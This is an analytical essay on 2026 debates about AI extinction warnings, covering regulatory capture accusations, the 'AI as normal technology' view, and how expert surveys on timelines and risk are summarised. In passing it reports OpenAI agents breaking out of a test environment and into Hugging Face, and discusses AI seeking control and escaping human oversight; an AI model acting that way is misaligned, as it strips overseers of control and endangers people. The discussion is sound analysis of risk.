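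This example uses invented numbers to show how a speaker's interests affect what a warning is worth as evidence. Suppose a reader thinks an executive is equally likely to believe in the danger or not. Because warnings are good publicity, an executive who believes in the danger would give one 90% of the time, and an executive who doesn't would give one 60% of the time. Hearing the warning should raise the reader's confidence that the executive believes in the danger only from 50% to 60%. Suppose also that 20% of employees who believe in the danger would resign in protest before their shares vested, but only 1% of those who don't believe in it would. Such a resignation should raise the reader's confidence that the employee believes in the danger from 50% to about 95%.

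Neither figure is the probability that AI is dangerous, because people can be right or wrong whether or not they are sincere. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), published in the Indian outlet Newslaundry, proposes a camp for those who think both that AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone.

### Rules that only large firms can meet

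Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Large firms can benefit from the cost of compliance, for example, because it weighs more heavily on smaller competitors. A licence that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 billion, but all the revenue of a start-up with sales of $10 million. The large company may be glad to pay for the licence if the cost forces the start-up out of the market.

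Sacks has repeatedly accused Anthropic of this. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, reports that in March 2026 he said Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", but granted that its reasons might be ideological rather than commercial. By August he was accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

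Gebru also uses the term "regulatory capture", but she fears rules that are too weak for large firms, whereas Sacks fears rules that are too strict for small ones. She thinks the companies are lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, and Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, share her concern and object to letting the companies decide how governments should treat them. Noah thinks Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed.

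Gebru's side and Sacks dislike some of the same proposals. Amodei and Altman supported an AI version of FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026). Gebru's side objects that the industry would police itself. Sacks called the proposal a "Trojan horse" because voluntary standards could become mandatory and put open models, which anyone can download and run, at a disadvantage (Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'*, 2026). He has a point about open models, since a rule requiring developers to monitor how people use their models, for instance, would be manageable for OpenAI but almost impossible for someone who has given a model away.

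The companies' behaviour in three cases fits Gebru's version better than Sacks's. In May 2023, when no US AI law was close to passing, Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. Days later he threatened to take OpenAI out of the European Union if it could not comply with the EU's planned AI law, though he soon withdrew the threat. The Nation saw the licences as a way to protect established companies, although OpenAI had proposed exempting models below a certain level of ability, so small projects would not have needed one. Time magazine reported that June that OpenAI had also tried to soften the EU law, which was close to passing, by lobbying officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk.

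In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all helped to defeat California's SB 1047, which The Obsolete Newsletter calls the first real attempt at binding AI safety rules in the United States. The bill, which the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. If large firms wanted strict rules to drive out small ones, they should have welcomed a bill they could afford to obey.

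Anthropic fits Sacks's theory best because it did support a law. In 2025 it was the only major AI company to back SB 53, a milder Californian bill that requires frontier developers to be open about safety, though OpenAI later said it could accept the bill (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The law's strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which excludes nearly every start-up. Anthropic might still gain commercially, though not by damaging start-ups, if the law cost its large rivals more than it cost Anthropic, or if customers trusted Anthropic more for supporting it.

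Companies can also want rules for a less sinister reason: a business can plan around a law more easily than around a president's changes of mind. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that in June 2026, executives who had supported Trump's promise of deregulation were complaining that his improvised crackdown on AI was worse than anything his predecessor had proposed.

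Political spending shows that the AI industry is divided over regulation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. The initial funding for the campaign for light regulation was at least five times Anthropic's donation. This suggests that most of the industry doesn't want strict rules, but it doesn't show what Anthropic hopes to gain.

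The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency, who has steered policy to the industry's benefit. By the standard he applies to Anthropic, that would be a reason to dismiss him, but it's fairer to consider his argument. In September he asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Any of them could have slowed down that day without it, but they say they can't stop their competitors from overtaking them if they act alone.

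Critics who say AI companies want strict rules to shut out start-ups are therefore mostly wrong about the years up to 2025. But there is good evidence that the companies want a large part in writing the rules, including Amodei's 2026 proposals, however sincere they are.

### Attention for one danger at the expense of another

The warnings can hide present harms only if attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Experiments can test whether this happens to readers, but it could also happen to legislators and editors, whose time is limited. A front page about extinction has less room for a lawsuit about nursing homes. But Lennard's own examples suggest that the effect is limited. Opposition to data centres and to AI in schools became a mass movement during three years when famous people kept warning about extinction.

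Bode also blames the neglect of present harms on corruption and on an administration that the technology industry "enthusiastically supported" and that has wrecked the regulators. By that explanation, companies would escape punishment for present harms even without headlines about extinction.

He also writes that Trump deliberately conflates doomsday talk with valid concerns about pollution, resource use and harm to workers. This effect seems more plausible than simple distraction. A politician who has persuaded voters that the extinction scare is nonsense can then dismiss complaints about a data centre's water supply as more nonsense. Critics who call the scare nonsense may be helping him if their readers remember only that worries about AI are exaggerated.

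How much the effort to reduce present harms competes with the effort to prevent future ones depends on the remedy. Incident reporting and independent testing could help a patient whom an algorithm has wrongly denied care, as well as someone worried about rogue AI agents. But a 60-day wait before developers can use a new model to help build the next one would not help the patient. The claim that warnings distract from present harms is reasonable when people must choose between remedies that each serve only one of these efforts, but nobody has established it as a general rule.

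### Who is to blame when software misbehaves

Gebru made the last accusation years before the September warnings. She told The Markup that describing language models as if they were people lets companies "relinquish their responsibility to build safe systems". The physicist Tobias Osborne similarly objects to debating superintelligence while the industry is doing "real harm right now" (1001rss).

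Wording can affect whom readers blame. "AI agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face" makes the agents sound like the culprits. "OpenAI failed to contain a test, and its software broke into another company" describes the same event but names the company responsible. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", in an essay quoted by 404 Media. That description can obscure the legal responsibility of the companies that build AI. But Clark also wrote that "the creature is of our own creation", which places responsibility on its makers.

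The September warnings don't fit the accusation well. Coxon accused two companies by name of "gambling with our lives", and Evan Hubinger admitted that his employer had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. The law Amodei later outlined would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fears were "becoming a panic", but even he holds the developers responsible for safety.

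Gebru's point about language still holds, and it applies to journalists at least as much as to executives. A reporter can correct the impression such language gives in one sentence by saying which company built the system, who approved the test and what they knew about the risk beforehand.

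## The view that AGI is not imminent and the coverage spreads panic

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, over decades. They present this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic laws nor scientific breakthroughs. They don't mean that its effects will be minor, since they call electricity and the internet normal too. Superintelligence, as people usually describe it, seems incoherent to them.

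Other doubters have different reasons. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level AI. The science writer Philip Ball thinks reporters trust the wrong people. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who wrote *The Techlash*, a book about coverage of big technology companies, thinks journalists have helped spread panic.

### Why a better model may change little at first

Narayanan and Kapoor divide a technology's progress into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, some people start to use them, and eventually organisations rearrange their work around them, which may also require new laws. A more capable model can speed up the early stages without speeding up the last. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies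 on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

Test scores can also mislead. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, prepared for a World Bank conference, Narayanan points out that passing the bar exam is not the same as doing a lawyer's job. The 2025 essay gives the example of Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which seemed accurate when the company validated it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Even when many people use AI, they may not use it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

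*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project team that wrote *AI 2027*, quotes these passages and replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users, when the boldest will set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, a habit that spread mostly without any decision by hospitals. It also points out that AI labs adopt new models fastest, with little regulation to slow them.

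The reply about the labs is strong if the danger comes from AI that speeds up AI research, but it does little to refute the claim about jobs. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will affect employment slowly, but disagreed with them about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that their argument about misuse had never depended on slow adoption, since a criminal can use a new model the day it comes out.

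### What they have revised

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. They also wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the software. Narayanan was more guarded at a conference in Seoul in July 2026. He called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). He said people should take the possibility seriously, though he was not very worried about it.

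This is a substantial revision, because the argument no longer applied to something it had once covered. Narayanan kept the narrower claim that nothing a company achieves in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The pair have also softened their position on what agents can do. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. In their newsletter, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues objected that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code. But they accepted "mounting evidence" that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August essay of theirs, based on two case studies, called "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which is a much weaker claim than "nowhere close".

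LeCun's best-known technical argument has fared worse. In a 2023 talk, he noted that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a 500-token answer would be right less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that a model never goes back to correct a mistake, but newer models often do. The argument is also hard to reconcile with agents that work for hours without getting lost.

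LeCun still doubts that language models are enough to reach human-level AI. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He has never said that human-level AI is impossible, and in 2024 he thought his own approach might take a decade to get there. On danger, he argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, however capable AI becomes. But an AI without that desire could still seek control because, as Hinton points out, control helps with almost any goal.

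Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption is almost designed to survive better models. They wrote in 2025 that a breakthrough "announced tomorrow" should not make anyone more sceptical of it. This also makes the argument hard to refute. They did make one testable prediction, that AI will not forecast events such as elections much better than teams of trained people using simple tools.

### Do people inside the industry know better?

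Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that warnings from inside a lab deserve no extra trust, though much of the September coverage assumed they did. He accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger were sincere. But when CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, Coxon cited the Hugging Face breach, which had been in the news for weeks, so Ball saw no "inside knowledge" in the answer. Ball is equally unimpressed by insiders' optimistic forecasts, such as Demis Hassabis's that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

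One reason to discount insiders' warnings is self-selection. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work among colleagues who believe the same. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful will reasonably think it could do enormous harm. Insiders may also have learned the argument from the same source, which would make many signatures on a warning weaker evidence. Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that its ideas had heavily influenced leaders at at least four of five top AI companies.

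In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a trained forecaster with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust both figures but would give more weight to the lower one, because earlier research found that specialists forecast worse than trained forecasters.

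On the progress of AI itself, however, the specialists have sometimes done better. Both groups in the tournament expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad years later than it did, in 2025, and the superforecasters were less accurate than the specialists. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the technical predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, made in 2021 as "eerily accurate", while his predictions about social effects mostly got the direction wrong. Insiders therefore seem more worth hearing on what models will be able to do than on how the world will respond, and a forecast of extinction depends on both.

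People who doubt that AGI is imminent can be biased too. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the 2025 essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true.

### A chain of guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' percentages for the risk of human extinction from AI are guesses, because the forecasters have neither similar past events nor a reliable theory to base them on. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause an extinction, but they can count small impacts and use physics to estimate how often large ones occur.

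A forecaster's good record on other questions would not do much to show that they can estimate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But few of the events they forecast would be that unlikely, and the error would barely worsen their score on each one. Detecting it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

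Estimating the risk of extinction also means multiplying several guesses. For that to happen, AI would have to keep improving quickly, pursue a goal that people don't share, escape control, gain enough power to kill everyone, and overcome every attempt to stop it. Someone who gives each of these steps a 60% chance, assuming the previous ones have happened, gets about 8% overall. Someone who gives each step 30% gets about 0.2%, so a twofold difference at each step produces a more than thirtyfold difference in the result.

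Better models don't provide the missing theory, so this argument is as strong in 2026 as it was in 2024. But some of the steps are now less speculative, because OpenAI's agents did break out of a test environment. Ball reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's objection that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. He adds that the staff could have switched the model off at any time, "had they been paying attention", which suggests that it was controllable but poorly supervised.

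A reader of the 2024 essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI would probably increase it. They had argued that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This is a reasonable principle for governments, but it doesn't establish how large the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

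### Laws made in fear

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that fear of a new technology produces bad law, and they cite two cases from the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to publish any bomb-making information online. Around the same time, the federal government restricted the export of encryption software because it feared criminals would use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption later made online banking and shopping possible.

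The examples are fair, but normal politics corrected both mistakes. Congress narrowed the bomb-making bill before passing it, and the courts and the executive eventually rolled back the encryption rules. Both cases also concern misuse by criminals, so they offer little guidance on AI that its own makers can't control.

Their practical objection to strict limits is stronger. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the leading models within months. If restrictions gain only a few months, they argue, governments should use that time to build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. This would mean helping schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software, and screening orders for synthetic DNA, though they admit that the American government is bad at this kind of coordination.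 They object less to voluntary testing before release, which they think could give defenders time to prepare.

People who doubt that AGI is imminent disagree about how much to regulate AI. Ball wants urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes, AI-generated child abuse images and breaches of artists' copyright. *Radical Optionality* summarises the position of Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer who prefers "permissionless innovation", with the government enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. The R Street Institute (2023), an American free-market think tank, likewise says professional bodies have an essential role in setting ethical norms and drawing attention to risks. A politician who cites Narayanan and Kapoor against all regulation is misusing their argument because, as a legal scholar points out in a Jotwell review, it doesn't extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes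 and other harms of existing AI.

### Panic or justified alarm?

A technology panic is a wave of public fear out of proportion to the harm a new technology does. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes how such panics repeat. First, people notice a new technology spreading and fear for those they consider vulnerable. Politicians take up the fear and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, as if nobody had studied the previous technology. Before they finish, the public has begun to worry about the next technology. Orben's examples include a 1941 study in which more than half of the children examined were judged severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film.

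Weiss-Blatt's Freethink article *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* opens with Time magazine's June 2023 cover, which read "THE END OF HUMANITY". She argues that frightening stories spread because people read them. A Guardian writer reported that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. She also faults reporters for seldom mentioning who pays for the warnings. The Future of Life Institute, for example, received a cryptocurrency donation worth more than half a billion dollars in 2021. She wants reporters to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who funds the work.

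These are good questions, but the answers can't show whether a warning is true. The questions also apply more to the campaigners of 2023 than to Coxon, who gave up his Anthropic shares to speak.

When Weiss-Blatt wrote the article, fear of AI was giving way to talk of opportunity, as her account would predict. The fear returned in September 2026. Sociologists who study moral panics, such as Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, also look for volatility, or fear that rises and falls suddenly. But justified fear can be volatile too, for instance during an epidemic. A panic differs from justified fear in being out of proportion to the danger, and judging that requires a measure of the danger that doesn't come from the coverage. No such measure exists for extinction from AI, so anyone who calls the alarm a panic is assuming that the danger is small.

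The timing of coverage is a partial test of whether the alarm is justified, since justified alarm should grow when new evidence appears. The summer of 2026 was mixed. The Hugging Face breach in July was new evidence, but the biggest wave of coverage came in September, after posts by Coxon and Hubinger that contained almost none.

Doubters often point to earlier scares that came to nothing. AI Futures Project responds by citing the economist Tyler Cowen, who on 3 March 2020 described two camps in the debate over the new coronavirus. One extrapolated the virus's growth and expected a pandemic. The other trusted that very bad outcomes are rare, even if it couldn't explain why this one wouldn't happen. The second camp would have been right about Halley's Comet, which frightened people in 1910, but it was wrong about COVID-19. Past false alarms are a reason to demand evidence for a new warning,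 but they don't make it unnecessary to examine that evidence. The record of extinction warnings can also contain only false alarms, because nobody would be left to record a true one.

After the excited reports of 1958 and 1970, decades passed without a thinking machine. Those failed predictions are a good reason to distrust anyone who confidently names a year, but they are little help in judging how dangerous such a machine would be.

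## What AI researchers believe about timing and danger

Most AI researchers have never signed an open letter or told a reporter how likely they think extinction is. Surveys are the best available way to find out what they believe and to check the accuracy of two phrases common in discussions of the warnings, "experts say" and "closer than expected".

### Who the experts are

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run the longest series of surveys. It writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results and compares them with those from 2016 and 2022.

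| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | about 17% | 15% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The survey's dates are for "high-level machine intelligence", a stricter standard than OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers only "most economically valuable work". A researcher could expect AGI by OpenAI's definition in the 2030s and still answer 2047 to the survey.

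The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, asked how likely scaling up current methods was to produce AGI for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Someone who holds this view could still expect AGI soon from a new method.

A 2025 survey from University College London had 53% more respondents than AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but only 4% of the researchers it contacted replied, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on survey methods. AI Impacts also criticizes the London team for not making clear how it chose whom to invite and for apparently excluding a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is judging a rival, but the response rates are easy to compare, and a larger sample is not much of an advantage when so few of the people invited reply.

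The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, repeatedly surveys a panel called LEAP and uses the word "experts" broadly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which reports answers from August and September, lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. A headline that began "AI researchers say" would therefore be wrong about most of the panel, though economists may well be better than programmers at predicting what AI will do to jobs.

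### How a median of 5% became "half of researchers"

AI Impacts asks some people how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It asks others how likely people's inability to control AI is to cause the same outcome. In 2022, the median answer was 5% among the 149 people who answered the general question and 10% among the 162 who answered the question about control.

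In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors wrote in a New York Times opinion essay that the survey had asked more than 700 researchers about AI risk, and that half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI systems. The total was right, but the "half" came from the 162 people who had answered the version of the question about control. The essay did not mention control, so readers would have taken the figure as an answer to the general question, for which the median was 5%.

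AI Impacts assigns the versions of the question at random, so 162 people can fairly represent the rest. But the people asked about losing control of AI gave the higher figure, even though extinction from that cause cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The same thing happened in 2023 with much larger groups, when the mean answer was 19.4% for the question about control and 16.2% for the general one. Perhaps naming a specific cause makes extinction easier to imagine.

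According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, news outlets covering the 2023 results in early January 2024 reported in various forms that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. This time journalists used the median, but they left out that the figure also covered human disempowerment. AI Impacts says it does not know how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, but thinks some evidence suggests the share is low.

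Academic writers also choose which survey figures to report. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives researchers' mean estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years, 14.4%, but the median was 5%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. The same paper says that 10% of experts "answered 2026" when asked about human-level AI, but the 10% in these surveys is the probability of an early date in a combined forecast, not the share of experts who gave that date.

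The same set of answers can produce all these figures. Suppose eleven researchers put the chance of extinction at 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 10, 10, 15, 40 and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 15%, because the two highest answers raise it. Five of the eleven, or 45%, give at least 10%. An editor could truthfully write "Researchers put extinction risk at 5%", "Average estimate of extinction risk is 15%" or "Nearly half of researchers see at least a 10% risk of extinction".

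If a slightly different question led the person who answered 5% to answer 10%, the median would double and "nearly half" would become "more than half", even though only one of the eleven people changed their answer. The original question might also have gone to four researchers who find the whole idea absurd and threw the invitation away. If they had replied with 0%, the median would have been 1%.

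| | Median | Mean | At least 10% | More than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original eleven answers | 5% | 15% | 45% | 27% |
| One person says 10% instead of 5% | 10% | 15% | 55% | 27% |
| Four more people answer 0% | 1% | 11% | 33% | 20% |

The last two columns differ because many people favor round numbers and answer exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues are inconsistent about this, writing "at least a 10% chance" in their summary and "greater than 10%" at one point in the text for nearly the same finding. Between 38% and 51% of their respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. The fairest short description of the 2023 survey is probably that the typical researcher put the risk at about 5% and that researchers disagreed widely.

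### Did worried researchers reply more often?

The 85% of invited researchers who didn't respond could have changed the result, as the four absent sceptics do in the example. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that they would have. Its invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk. It paid people to take part, which should attract some who don't care about the subject. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few people quit because of the questions about extinction.

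People who said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5%. This is the survey's best evidence that campaigners who rushed to respond did not produce the overall figure. But if researchers who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, the 5% looks more like a common first guess than a conclusion from expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* likewise finds that many AI experts know little about the central ideas of AI safety. However, surveyed researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so the worry does not obviously come from ignorance.

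*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may also be biased by including too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. These researchers might give early dates for AGI without being especially afraid of it.

Self-selection can have a large effect when nobody tries to limit it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered almost the same question about extinction or disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. The audience also answered more than two years after the researchers did and chose from ranges, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference.

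The format of a question can matter even more than who answers it. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the others'. AI Impacts replies that nobody has repeated this result, and that someone who believed the risk was one in a million would probably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. The second point seems right for most respondents, but it does not show that 5% is accurate.

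### Have the forecasts moved closer?

The date AI researchers forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2022 and 2023, so a change of wording cannot explain the larger shift.

The dates are much less reliable than the shift. In 2023, respondents who were asked to name the year when high-level machine intelligence would have an even chance of existing put it 17 years away. Respondents who were asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. Others were asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks, which sounds like nearly the same thing, and their combined forecast was 2116. A journalist could get either "AI to outperform humans by 2047"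 or "Full automation a century away" from the same paper.

Forecasts for particular abilities moved less. Of 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, researchers expected 21 sooner than before and 11 later, and the average date moved by one year. The 2023 forecast of 2047 was earlier than the 2022 forecast, but it falls within the range given a decade before. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050.

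Respondents did not become more fearful as their forecasts moved earlier. The share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, while answers to the two questions specifically about extinction hardly changed. News stories that assume earlier forecasts go with greater perceived danger would therefore have been wrong about 2023, when two famous open letters warned of the danger.

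AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its methods page still lists the results as "coming soon". The latest published figures in the series therefore predate reasoning models, agents that work for hours, and other developments between 2024 and 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives newer figures, from April and May 2026. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants moved by no more than one point either way. The typical expert on this panel had come to expect a slightly larger impact from AI but had not become alarmed.

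The institute also asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90% or more of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. But these dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20%, the experts' forecast implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and an even chance by some date between 2050 and 2065. The institute's heading, that the median forecast is for AGI "by 2050", makes this easy to miss.

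The institute had earlier asked members what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a probability. But the average would also be 23% if every member were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and that would not show how likely they thought rapid progress was. The institute changed its report after readers objected in the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025). AIGazine still describes experts as "putting 23% odds on rapid AI progress".

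Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) similarly complains that the institute's blog post about a later round called superforecasters "bullish" when the full report was more nuanced. In both cases the problem began in the researchers' own summary, before journalists reported on it.

The *AI 2027* forecasters at first thought 2027 the most likely year. They have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier, by much more than the panel did. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure the forecasters later raised to about 75%. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and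 Halstead, 2026) reported that the team's forecasts moved only slightly earlier in August.

The large change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slowed down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had given even odds of one arriving before 2029.

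Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

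People who are that surprised should change their minds, and these forecasters did so publicly. But the estimate covers one company, and METR said it would not be surprised by any overall figure between 1.3 and 3. If the figure were 1.3, most of the forecasters' surprise would disappear. Lifland and colleagues checked the date against several simpler methods. Most pointed to 2027, but these methods rely heavily on the same recent burst of progress and on companies' reports about themselves. A year earlier, METR (2025) had run a pilot survey asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they expected from AI that speeds up AI research.

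"Closer than expected" accurately describes the views of AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 and applies much more strongly to those of a few specialist forecasters in late 2026. No published survey shows whether most researchers agreed with those forecasters.

### What AI could do by late 2026

The clearest evidence that AI has progressed faster than experts expected comes from mathematics. AI had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, domain experts had put the chance of this at only 8.6%, and superforecasters at 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

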